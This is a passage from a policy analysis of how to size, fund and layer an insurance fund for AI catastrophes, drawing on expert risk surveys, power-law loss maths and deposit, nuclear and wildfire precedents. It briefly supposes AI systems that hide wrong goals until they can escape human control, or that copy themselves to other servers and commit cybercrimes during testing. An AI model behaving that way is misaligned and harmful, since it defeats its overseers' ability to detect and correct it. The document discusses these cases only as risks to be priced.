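Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question, and they gave a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' training data probably included the published surveys, and they mentioned experts, polls or forecasts in 18% of their explanations. Their narrow range is therefore not a reason for confidence, and counting them as extra experts would count the same human opinions twice.

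If *V* is $10 quadrillion and each probability is converted to a constant annual probability over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% gives an expected loss of about $0.5 trillion a year. The researchers' median of 5% gives $6.9 trillion, and the safety leaders' 25% gives $39 trillion. Using the researchers' mean of 16.2% instead of their median raises their figure to $24 trillion. Expected loss is proportional to probability, which is an argument for using the mean, but the mean lets a minority with very high estimates largely determine the answer.

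These calculations also treat disempowerment as equal in harm to everyone dying. One respondent at the summit put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. If someone splits a 25% probability into 10% for extinction and 15% for disempowerment, and considers disempowerment a tenth as bad, the expected loss falls by more than half, although the total probability is still 25%.

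The panel also forecast whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. This smaller event is closer to what a fund would cover. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. A 62% chance spread evenly over the forecast period is about 4% a year.

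An event counts toward the forecast if it causes either 50 deaths or a $100 billion loss. At $10 million a life, 50 deaths are worth $500 million, one two-hundredth of the other threshold, so the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss could be well below 4%. The forecast is better evidence about how often the fund might face a serious claim than about how large the claim would be.

### What specific disasters might cost

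The most quoted figure for the cost of an AI disaster comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. In its worst case, a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage reduces US output by several trillion dollars over five years, because insurers withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI, regulators tighten the rules and investors pull out.

Each step in this argument is plausible, but the number is poorly supported. The report cites two cyberattack scenarios from 2014 and 2015 and does not model an AI disaster. In its main historical precedent, the September 11 attacks, the total cost was less than three times the direct loss of life and property by the report's own figures, while going from $100 billion to, say, $3 trillion is a factor of 30. The size of that factor matters a great deal to a fund that covers lost business, but hardly at all to one that covers only injury and physical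 damage.

More detailed models exist for disasters that AI might cause or worsen. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a cyberattack on a major payment system would cost the world $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* reports a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion across the scenario's three versions. Since $3.5 trillion is the weighted average, the modellers must have given most of the weight to the milder versions. Their pandemic scenario averages $13.6 trillion. Both estimates rest on an explicit economic model, which makes them firmer than the AI figure, but neither measures how much AI changes the risk.

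The probability is less certain than the cost. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the chance of such an attack is roughly 3.3%, or once in 30 years. Multiplying the $3.5 trillion cost by that probability gives an expected loss of about $117 billion a year, 25 times the figure for the running example with α = 0.8 and a cap of $100 trillion. The Record notes that the British government had found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

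More fundamentally, analysts cannot yet list the AI events that need a price. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Repeating this moves events from the unimagined category to the imagined one. As in the running example, their model treats the frequency of events and the size of each loss separately.

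*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests copying an exercise that the US Treasury already runs for terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario of one imaginary attack, and insurers estimate the losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers in the program must take part, and at least 90% respond. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The whole program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

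The authors concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off others, which would make it much harder to price than a single attack at a known address. But they argue that a cyberattack or an epidemic damages the same kinds of property and people whether or not AI is involved, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001. This argument is persuasive for disasters up to perhaps a few hundred billion dollars, where insurers can add up damage to things they already cover, but not for loss of control, where no comparable claims exist. Insurers are also less able to estimate harm to uninsured people, whom a catastrophe fund might have to pay.

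The Treasury's exercise covers the cost of an attack but not its probability. An AI version would need both, which would bring back the problem of the cap. Suppose the first three scenarios are a $50 billion event with a 1% yearly chance, a $500 billion event with a 0.1% chance and a $5 trillion event with a 0.01% chance. Each adds $500 million to the expected yearly loss. A fourth scenario, ten times as costly and a tenth as likely, would add the same amount, as would a fifth. This is the α = 1.0 pattern, with the largest scenario acting as *H*, so the expected loss depends on how many scenarios the writers include. The 1-in-200-year loss is $50 billion whether they include three or five.

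## Choosing the fund target and deciding who pays above it

The 1-in-200-year loss is an obvious candidate for the fund target because it stays the same when an analyst adds more extreme scenarios above it, whereas the expected loss can grow with each addition. Designers can choose other rules, but under any of them a finite fund leaves the largest losses for someone else to pay.

### Rules for setting a target

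A designer could set the target at any of these amounts:

- a multiple of the expected yearly loss
- a return-period loss, such as the 1-in-200-year loss
- expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst stated share of years
- the cost of a named worst scenario
- a fixed share of exposure, meaning the total amount at risk, such as all insured bank deposits
- whatever the industry can afford

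In the running example an event happens in 10% of years, so the chance that a year's loss exceeds *x* billion dollars is 0.1 × *x*^(−α). Setting that chance equal to 1/*T* gives the *T*-year loss:

*x* = (*T*/10)^(1/α)

With *T* = 200 and α = 1.0, this is $20 billion. If α is above 1, expected shortfall for the worst 0.5% of years is the 1-in-200-year loss times α/(α − 1).

| Target, in billions of dollars | α = 1.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 0.8 |
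|---|---|---|---|
| 25 times the expected yearly money loss | 7.5 | infinite | infinite |
| 25 times the expected yearly covered loss, with a cap of $100 billion | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| 1-in-200-year loss | 7 | 20 | 42 |
| 1-in-1,000-year loss | 22 | 100 | 316 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.5% of years | 22 | infinite | infinite |
| Expected shortfall of the covered loss, same cap | 18 | 52 | 82 |
| Named scenario with $100 billion of direct damage | 100 | 100 | 100 |

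When the mean loss is infinite, the fund target can't be a multiple of the expected monetary loss. It can't be based on expected shortfall either, because the average over the worst years is then infinite too. Capping the loss makes both measures finite, but their values then depend largely on the cap. With α = 0.8, expected shortfall is $229 billion if no event can cost more than $1 trillion, $831 billion if the cap is $100 trillion, and $2.3 trillion if it is $10 quadrillion.

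Basing the target on covered losses avoids this problem, since the law fixes the fund's cap. But a multiple of the expected covered loss gives less protection as the tail gets fatter. With a multiple of 25, a single year's loss exceeds the target about once in 185 years when α = 1.5 and once in 116 years when α = 0.8. The rule also cannot help the designer choose the cap, which is the harder choice and has to be made before calculating the target.

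Return-period losses exist for every α. The usual objection is that they ignore how large losses can get beyond the chosen point. Two industries could have the same 1-in-200-year loss of $20 billion, even if one could never lose more than $25 billion and the other could lose $25 trillion. This is a serious flaw in a rule for a bank, which has to survive its losses. It matters less for a fund whose liability stops at a cap, because whoever pays above the cap bears the difference between the two industries.

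Even when a return-period loss exists, it can be hard to estimate because it depends on α and on how often events happen, and nobody has measured either for AI catastrophes. If events happened in 20% of years instead of 10%, the 1-in-200-year loss would rise to $12 billion, $40 billion and $101 billion for the three values of α.

Overestimating α is more dangerous than underestimating it. If a designer assumes that α is 1.5 and sets the target at $7 billion, but α is really 0.8, losses will exceed the target about once in 49 years instead of once in 200. If the designer assumes 0.8 and α is really 1.5, the target will be $42 billion and losses will exceed it about once in 2,750 years, which wastes money but protects the victims.

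Choosing a fund target from a named scenario requires no loss distribution, and people who know no statistics can argue about whether the scenario is realistic. But the scenario doesn't show how likely losses are to exceed the target. In the example, losses exceed $100 billion once in 10,000 years when α = 1.5 and about once in 400 years when α = 0.8.

Setting the target as a share of exposure works best when someone can count the exposure. Deposit insurers can, because banks report their insured deposits, but AI has no equivalent total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites forecasts of the 2030 market for AI agents that range from about $100 billion to $5 trillion, so a 1% target could mean $1 billion or $50 billion. Neither forecast measures the harm that agents could do to people outside the market. Company accounts make it easier to judge what the industry can afford, but a target based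 on that follows the industry's finances and may have little to do with the danger.

### The return period decides who bears the rest

Over 50 years, losses have a 22% chance of exceeding a 1-in-200-year target in at least one year. For a 1-in-1,000-year target, the chance is 5%.

The table below shows the share of the expected money loss that falls above the target. It assumes the fund starts each year full and pays every dollar of loss up to the target. It also assumes no event costs more than $100 trillion, because without a limit the shares would be meaningless for the two fatter tails.

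| Target | α = 1.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-200-year loss | 24% | 68% | 86% |
| 1-in-1,000-year loss | 14% | 55% | 74% |
| 1-in-10,000-year loss | 6% | 37% | 48% |

When α = 1.5, a fund holding the 1-in-200-year loss covers about three-quarters of the expected loss, so who pays above that level matters little. With the same target, the fund covers only 14% when α = 0.8, and raising the target from $42 billion to $316 billion still leaves nearly three-quarters of the expected loss for others to pay.

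A bigger target also makes overruns larger when they happen. Under a power law, half of the losses that exceed any target are more than 2^(1/α) times that target. When α = 1.0, that factor is 2, so the median loss that exceeds a $20 billion fund is about $40 billion, which leaves about $20 billion unpaid. The median loss that exceeds a $100 billion fund leaves about $100 billion unpaid.

A legislature that chooses the 1-in-200-year target over the 1-in-1,000-year target is therefore deciding who pays for the slice of losses between them. With α = 1.0, that slice runs from $20 billion to $100 billion, and an event reaches it once in 200 years on average. Statistics can't settle whether AI companies, taxpayers or victims should bear those losses.

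### How existing schemes chose their size

**US bank deposits.** The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when a bank fails, from a fund that banks pay into. Its target is 2% of insured deposits, and the law sets a minimum of 1.35%. *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026* (Felton 2025) explains how the FDIC arrived at 2%. Staff used the fund's income and losses from 1950 to 2010 to estimate what balance would have kept it above zero through two banking crises without raising banks' charges during either. The fund would have needed about 2% before the crisis that began in 2008 and more than 2.25% before the one in the late 1980s. The staff therefore describe 2% as a minimum goal and oppose treating it as a ceiling.

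This number was not based on expected loss, and recent losses show why that would have been a poor guide. From 2016 to 2022, bank failures cost the fund an average of about $172 million a year. In 2023, five failures cost it $18.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much, not counting the part the FDIC is recovering through a special charge.

Mitchell and Kleinpaste (2026), writing for the American Bankers Association, object that the 2% target was set during a crisis from one historical simulation. The association represents banks that pay the charge, but the objection has some merit. Two crises in sixty years provide only two observations of the tail, and a third could be worse than either.

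The fund has also never reached its 2% target. The FDIC (2026) reports a ratio of 1.48% for the second quarter of 2026, and Crane Data quotes the agency's balance figure of $161.1 billion. Reaching the target would take about $57 billion more. Still, the Kansas City Fed reports that the FDIC proposed in June 2026 to reduce the charge on small banks because the ratio had passed the legal minimum.

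**European bank resolution.** The EU's Single Resolution Fund helps deal with failing banks in the 21 countries of the Banking Union. The Single Resolution Board, which runs it, puts the balance at more than €81 billion at the end of 2025. The target is at least 1% of covered deposits, and because the fund has reached it, banks will probably pay nothing for a third year in a row. Under this share-of-exposure rule, the target rises when deposits grow, even if the banks have become safer, and a higher estimate of losses would not change it.

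**US nuclear accidents.** The size of the Price-Anderson pool depends on the number of reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident caused more damage than that, the owners of 95 reactors would owe up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion together. With a possible 5% surcharge and the site's own insurance, the total is more than $16 billion. If some reactors closed, the pool would shrink, but an accident at one of the others would be just as harmful.

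The money would arrive slowly because annual charges are limited to keep them affordable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), owners would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years, which could delay payments to victims. For a 2021 report to Congress, the NRC had to review the condition of the industry, the state of knowledge about nuclear safety and the availability of private insurance. It also considered the burden of larger charges on owners. Knowledge about safety has some bearing on expected loss, but the formula for the pool doesn't include it.

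No accident has reached the industry's shared layer. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the private insurance limit. The pool's long record therefore shows that the first layer works, but the much larger second layer is untested.

California created its Wildfire Fund in 2019 to pay claims when a large utility's equipment starts a fire. The fund's initial capacity was about $21 billion (California Wildfire Fund, 2025), which looked ample after the first two fires, Kincade in 2019 and Dixie in 2021. Pacific Gas and Electric estimated its total liabilities at $1.3 billion for Kincade and $2.15 billion for Dixie, and the fund covers only amounts above $1 billion per year.

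Then the Eaton Fire started in January 2025 in the territory of another utility, Southern California Edison. The California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund, heard in May 2026 that this fire alone could use up the fund, which held $14.4 billion in assets at the end of March. Legislators had already closed the fund to fires that started after September 19, 2025, and created a new account of up to $18 billion for later fires.

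*California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that a later state study found a lasting fund would need about $36 billion for a 75% chance of staying solvent for 20 years. If the risk of failure is the same each year, that corresponds to failing about once in 70 years. The study's standard is a quantile, like a return-period loss, and is looser than one year in 200. According to von Kaenel (2026), in *Wildfire report ups pressure on California to overhaul insurance, utilities*, the study leaves politicians to decide who should bear most of the cost.

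The US federal terrorism insurance program has no fund. The Treasury shares insurers' losses after an attack, and under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, neither the government nor insurers have to pay for insured losses above $100 billion in a year. Congress chose that round number in 2002 and did not adjust it for inflation. Insurers modelled an attack on nuclear power plants for the Treasury and estimated that it would cost more than twice the limit.

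None of the five numbers came from a calculation of expected loss. The designers of an AI fund can borrow only some of the methods used instead, because they have no sixty-year record to replay and no total like insured deposits to take a percentage of. They could use California's approach, which requires a model of losses but doesn't require the mean loss to be finite, or they could follow the nuclear pool and start from what each firm can pay.

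### What can sit above the fund

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches a "coverage tower" for AI catastrophes, in which different payers cover successive layers of the same loss. Private insurers cover the first layer, and the tower could also include a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds, shared liability across the industry, and a government backstop. The report predicts that governments will supply most of the capacity for the largest risks. The tower's proportions are illustrative and its layers have no dollar amounts, so it doesn't show how large a fund should be. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes a simpler version with required private insurance, a shared industry pool, and federal reinsurance.

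#### Charges after the event

A government can charge the surviving firms once a loss has exceeded the fund. The Lawfare proposal for joint liability among frontier AI firms is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, in which the remaining insurers pay a failed insurer's customers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that firms liable for each other's losses would have a reason to monitor each other and might set up mutual insurance, as many large US law firms have.

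This arrangement ties up no money in the long periods when nothing happens, but firms have to pay just after a catastrophe. FDIC staff want a large fund partly because higher charges in a crisis would hit banks when they can least afford them and would reduce lending. AI firms would face the same problem, and there are far fewer of them than there are reactors in the nuclear pool. If one of five equal contributors fails, the pool loses a fifth of its money, compared with about 1% if there are 95.

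#### A developers' mutual

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* offers Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures the owners of US nuclear plants and polices their safety practices, as a model for the mutual. Dattani and two co-authors want an AI mutual to enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow for this work and that most lawsuits end in settlements lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

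A mutual is unlikely to form without government pressure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends requiring insurance for catastrophic risks but not routine ones. The requirement would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by a single company that cover only that company. A captive would let a firm meet the requirement while keeping all the risk.

The case for a mutual is stronger on safety than on money. Developers who agree to inspect each other's systems may prevent some catastrophes. But unless the mutual buys reinsurance, it can pay no more than its members can raise together, and when α is below 1, pooling does not reduce their risk.

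#### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from investors who have no other connection to the industry. They work in these steps:

1. Investors buy the bonds, and the proceeds go into a separate account.
2. The fund pays the investors a regular return for taking the risk.
3. If a defined catastrophe happens before the bonds mature, the fund takes the money in the account and uses it to pay claims.
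4. If none happens, the investors get their money back.

Catastrophe bonds put the money in place before the event, so the fund does not depend on anyone's ability to pay later. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that these bonds could cover risks that ordinary insurance cannot and push AI labs towards stricter safety standards.

The bonds have a finite expected loss for any α, because investors can lose only what they put in. Suppose the bonds cover the $10 billion of losses between $20 billion and $30 billion. The expected payout is $8 million a year when α = 1.5, $41 million when α = 1.0 and $77 million when α = 0.8. The fair price therefore varies ninefold, and investors who can't tell which α is right will probably ask for a return near or above the top of that range.

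*Underwriting the Agent Economy* doubts that a bond market could find the right price on its own, since AI companies know much more about their systems than investors do. Someone would still have to pay for a detailed assessment before the bonds were issued. The paper also notes that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of coverage in the cyber market, because holding the full amount of coverage in advance is expensive. The bonds could add a useful layer of a few billion dollars, but on present evidence they could not cover most of the losses above a fund sized for a 1-in-200-year loss.

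#### A government backstop

Governments can borrow more than any insurer and can spread a loss over all taxpayers and many years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that governments already act as insurers of last resort, because they cannot credibly promise to abandon the victims of a disaster. On this view, they would do better to agree on the terms beforehand and ask for something in return, such as security requirements, disclosure or a contribution from the firms. Governments could also share summary results from classified tests of AI models to help insurers set prices.

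A government "backstop" can be a promise to pay or only a promise to consider paying. The report presents the government as the third layer of the nuclear scheme, but the Price-Anderson Act only commits Congress to decide whether more relief is needed after the pool runs out. The Congressional Research Service points out that the act names no source for that money. Victims of a $50 billion nuclear accident would therefore have a claim on about $16 billion, and any further compensation would depend on Congress.

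The FDIC can draw on a Treasury credit line to pay depositors quickly, but the loan does not improve the balance of its insurance fund, because the fund has to repay it. FDIC staff regard the credit line as suitable only for unforeseen losses. An AI fund with a similar credit line could pay victims within weeks of a catastrophe, but someone would still have to bear the loss later.

The current US administration has shown little interest in taking on AI losses. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused in September 2026 to give AI labs a "liability shield". Bessent objected to companies that warn of a 10% chance of extinction and then ask the government to take over their liability. "These labs need to take responsibility for themselves," he said, and he added that they could slow down whenever they liked.

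A shield reduces what the responsible firm owes, while a backstop pays victims what the firm cannot. Congress could create a backstop that left every developer liable for as much as it could pay, which would be consistent with Bessent's objection. His statement still makes an early federal promise less likely, but firms can't know from it what would happen after a disaster, when millions of voters might be among the victims. Firms that expect a rescue have less reason to insure themselves.

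#### Nothing

A legislature can also choose not to arrange any cover for losses above a certain level. US law does this for terrorism losses above $100 billion, and nearly all AI losses currently have no such cover. Victims then bear whatever the responsible firm cannot pay. This saves the industry and the government money, and it may be reasonable for losses so large that no promise to pay would be credible. If legislators choose it for smaller losses, they should tell the public, because people who believe that a fund protects them may not buy their own insurance.

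### When the event ruins the people meant to pay

A single catastrophe could weaken several of the layers above the fund at once. Suppose a promise to pay $100 billion rests on $20 billion in the fund, $10 billion in catastrophe bonds, and charges of $14 billion on each of five AI firms. If the firm that caused the event goes bankrupt, $86 billion is left to pay claims. If investors then pull out of the industry and the other four firms can pay only half of what they owe, $58 billion is left.

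Ordinary measures of financial strength can overstate the value of a firm's pledge because they don't measure how likely the firm is to be insolvent after an AI catastrophe. A firm might have a 1% chance of becoming insolvent in a normal year and a 50% chance in the year of a catastrophe. The fund collects only in a catastrophe year, so a $14 billion pledge from that firm is worth about $7 billion to the fund, not the $13.9 billion implied by the normal-year risk.

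California has already faced a milder version of this problem. The Wildfire Fund has agreed to speed up advance payments to Southern California Edison for Eaton Fire settlements, partly to support the utility's financial stability. Edison's customers still need electricity and will keep paying for it after the fire, but an AI developer whose model caused a catastrophe might lose its customers within days. Regulators might also order it to withdraw the model that earned its revenue.

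The other developers could suffer too, even if their own systems were safe. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. A catastrophe that destroyed confidence in AI could therefore cause a stock market crash. Even insurers with no AI policies would then lose money on their investments, just when the fund needed them to pay.

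Collecting money in advance helps only if the fund keeps it in assets that would hold their value through the event. A fund that held shares in the companies whose risks it insured would shrink just before it had to pay its largest claims. Deposit insurance is a better model because its fund holds government debt. Gentry's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board* records $1.2 billion of interest on US Treasury securities in one quarter. Short-term government bonds earn less than shares over the long run, but the fund could sell them during a crash without a large loss.

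Most designs spend the fund first and charge the firms afterwards, so in the worst events they depend on the firms, which are the least reliable payers. A designer could instead have surviving firms repay the cost of a moderate event, with a government credit line supplying cash in the meantime, and keep the fund for an event that cripples the industry. But firms would then face bills more often, and a series of moderate events could weaken them before a large one.

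Foreign reinsurers and investors can provide funding that is somewhat independent of the loss, but only for events that stay within one country or one industry. A cyberattack that exploited a flaw shared by the world's most popular AI models would hit the reinsurers' customers everywhere. The collateral in a catastrophe bond would still exist, but the attack might also target the banks and payment systems that hold and transfer it.

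A government is the last payer to fail. The US Treasury could borrow $100 billion, about 0.3% of the country's annual output, without much difficulty even during a recession. An engineered pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would be harder to pay for, because the government would have to find relief money while tax revenue was falling and hospitals, schools and unemployed workers also needed help. It could always create more dollars, but if the catastrophe had destroyed much of what people wanted to buy, the extra dollars would mostly raise prices.

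## Setting the levy rate

A levy only has to cover what the fund has promised to pay, so a designer can calculate a rate even when the total loss has no finite average. Suppose the fund pays the first $20 billion of each event and somebody else bears the rest. In the running example, setting *H* to 20 (in billions of dollars) in the earlier formula for the mean cost of a capped event gives the fund's mean payment per event. The expected yearly payout is a tenth of that, because an event happens in 10% of years. The table compares this payout with the expected yearly loss when no event can cost more than $10 quadrillion.

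| | α = 1.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly payout by the fund | $0.26 billion | $0.40 billion | $0.51 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $0.30 billion | $1.7 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Share of the loss that the fund covers | 85% | 23% | 4% |

Lowering α from 1.5 to 0.8 doubles the fund's expected payout. Raising the yearly chance of an event from 10% to 20% also doubles it, so the frequency of events matters as much to the levy as the tail does. A designer who cannot choose between the three values of α can average the expected payouts, which gives $0.39 billion, though this average would be infinite if losses had no limit.

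The bottom row shows the drawback of this convenience. When α = 0.8, a levy that exactly matches the fund's expected payout leaves the backstop or the victims to cover 96% of the expected loss.

### Building the rate

With α = 1.0, a designer could build the yearly levy from four parts:

1. **Expected payout:** $0.40 billion.
2. **Margin for uncertainty:** $0.62 billion. If α is really 0.8 and events are twice as frequent as assumed, the expected payout is $1.02 billion, and the margin covers the difference.
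3. **Administration:** $0.05 billion, an invented figure for staff, inspections and claims handling.
4. **Filling the fund:** $2 billion. This brings the balance to $20 billion in ten years, before interest and claims.

The total is $3.07 billion a year. The first two parts of the levy come to about 2.5 times the expected payout, a margin similar to the one commercial insurers add. Trout reports that insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, so they charge about 1.7 to 2.5 times what they expect to pay. Their markup also has to cover expenses, which a public fund lists separately, and profit, which it does not need.

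Insurers told Trout that covering a developer's catastrophic risks might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, for limits up to a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year. However, the rate should fall as the limit rises, because larger losses are less likely. Trout also expects that few insurers would offer much more than $500 million at any price.

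The levy depends most on how quickly the fund is filled. Filling it in five years would raise the total to about $5.1 billion a year, and taking twenty years would lower it to $2.1 billion. Interest would reduce the payments slightly, since at 3%, $1.74 billion a year would reach $20 billion in ten years.

Once full, the fund would earn $0.6 billion a year at the same interest rate, more than its expected payout for any of the three values of α. The levy could then fall to about $0.5 billion, which would still cover the margin and administration.

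In an October 2026 essay, *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. The levy would take 3.1% of that revenue while the fund was filling and 0.5% afterwards. Including Google and other developers would lower both percentages. But a firm would owe the levy even in a year when it lost money.

### Revenue, computing power or usage

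Revenue is the easiest levy base to administer because tax authorities already check it, and a firm with revenue can usually pay something. But it doesn't measure danger. One of Trout's examples of a possible catastrophe is an AI model that copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes while still in testing, when it would not have earned anything. For a company like Google, officials would also have to decide how much of its advertising revenue comes from AI.

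AI revenue also changes too fast for a fixed percentage to raise a steady amount. According to figures Trout collected in 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion and OpenAI's projected revenue for the year was $13 billion. A 3.1% levy on their combined revenue would have raised less than $0.5 billion, compared with $3.1 billion on Todd's figure for 2026. A law could instead fix the amount to collect and recalculate the percentage every year.

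A levy based on computing power applies to models before they earn anything. Trout would charge developers for each training run according to its "effective compute", which is the number of calculations multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. A government agency would estimate that factor. If the agency underestimated progress in algorithms, developers could build more capable models without paying more. A charge on training would also not cover the computing power that firms later use to run millions of copies of a model.

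A levy based on usage would more closely track the number of chances for something to go wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers work with model providers to track how much AI their customers use. But a thousand words of homework help would count the same as a thousand words of instructions to a power grid. The rate would also need frequent changes, because incidents per unit of usage have fallen fast. Nobody can reliably meter models that people download and run on their own computers.

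Revenue is probably the best base for filling the fund, with a minimum charge on very large training runs so that developers also pay for models they have not released. None of the three bases measures how careful a developer is.

### Charging for the whole harm

The levy described so far raises enough money to pay the fund's claims. A corrective charge, or Pigouvian tax, is meant to make developers pay for all the harm they can expect to cause. A firm that pays for the full expected harm of an activity will continue only if the activity is worth more to it than the harm costs others. The charge works by changing what firms do, so the revenue does not have to go to the fund.

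The corrective charge includes losses above the fund's cap, so it depends heavily on α and on the largest loss assumed possible. If losses are limited to $10 quadrillion, the charge would be 0.3% of the $100 billion in revenue when α = 1.5, 1.7% when α = 1.0 and 12% when α = 0.8. Lowering the limit to $100 trillion would reduce the 12% to 4.6%. Without a limit, the charge would be infinite when α is 1.0 or 0.8.

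Adding extinction makes the problem much worse, because the superforecasters' 0.38% probability implied an expected loss of about $0.5 trillion a year, five times the two companies' revenue. A charge that size would amount to a ban. A ban might be the right policy if the estimate were sound, but a government should then defend it openly instead of presenting it as a tax rate.

Trout notes that an insurance premium can be wrong overall and still reward care correctly, provided it falls by the right amount when a firm takes more care. But that amount depends on how large the harm is. If an industry halved the number of events, its corrective charge should fall by $0.15 billion a year when α = 1.5 and by $6 billion when α = 0.8, with the $10 quadrillion limit.

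A government could avoid this calculation by choosing the precautions it wants and offering discounts just large enough to make firms adopt them. It would then need to estimate what the precautions cost, which is easier than estimating the expected cost of a catastrophe. It would still have to judge which precautions are worthwhile.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts could impose a corrective charge case by case. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards does little to deter them. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe.

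Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an AI system that reveals it has the wrong goals before it can do much damage, and its developer can reprogram it or shut it down. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover only the small harm that happened. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the people responsible should also pay for the uninsurable risk they created.

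A simple formula shows how large the punitive damages would have to be. Suppose a developer's conduct has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that costs *V*, and a probability *q* of causing a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. To make the developer face the whole expected harm, the damages in each near-miss case must equal

*p* × *V* / *q*

If *p* is one in a million, *V* is $10 trillion and *q* is 1%, the damages are $1 billion, which a large developer could pay. If *p* is one in 10,000, they are $100 billion, which the developer could not pay, and this is the problem the proposal was meant to solve. Mandatory insurance could increase the amount a court can collect. Weil's framework, presented at an event listed by Harvard College (2026), includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

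The formula also shows that the proposal fails when *q* is close to zero. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter catastrophes that rarely produce near misses. This is a serious gap, because a system that hides its goals until it can act on them might be both the most dangerous kind and the least likely to cause an earlier, smaller harm that someone could sue over.

Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would give heavy weight to whether reducing the smaller harm also tends to reduce the uninsurable risk. This is sensible, but a jury would need good evidence of how the two are connected.

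Trout raises four other objections:

- Punitive damages for harm that has not happened would be new to US law and might violate the constitutional right to due process.
- It may be hard to find small harms that are linked to uninsurable risks.
- Courts would make inconsistent estimates without using all the available information.
- The signal to developers would be so indirect that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

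The third objection is the strongest for setting a charge, because a court would have to estimate *p* and *V*, the two numbers experts disagree on most. Large, unpredictable awards could also make insurance harder to get. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that limiting punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, although scholars disagree about whether the public would benefit.

The US government currently prefers liability to new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better. But courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user of an AI agent must pay for the damage it causes, and they would have to settle that before punitive damages could send developers a clear signal.

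### A government insurer with risk-based fees

Trout would charge developers before anything goes wrong. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, favors mandatory private insurance for catastrophes that insurers can handle and leaves strictly uninsurable ones to the government. His AI Disaster Insurance Program would deal with the second group:

1. Every developer that trains a model above a set level of effective compute has to join.
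2. A government agency estimates how harmful each of several disasters would be.
3. Independent experts and the developers themselves estimate the probability of each disaster, in a survey repeated perhaps every year.
4. The government combines the estimates into a fee for each training run.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents answer each question and predict how others will answer. They earn more for an answer that is more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 25% of respondents say a disaster has a probability above 1%, but the average prediction was 10%, that answer earns a high score. People who hold a view tend to expect others to share it, so they can usually expect to score highest by answering honestly.

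Honesty is the best strategy only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest, and developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests making independent experts the great majority of respondents, paying more for good answers, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. As he notes, the last option would let developers raise their competitors' fees, so it could give them a reason to overstate the risk instead.

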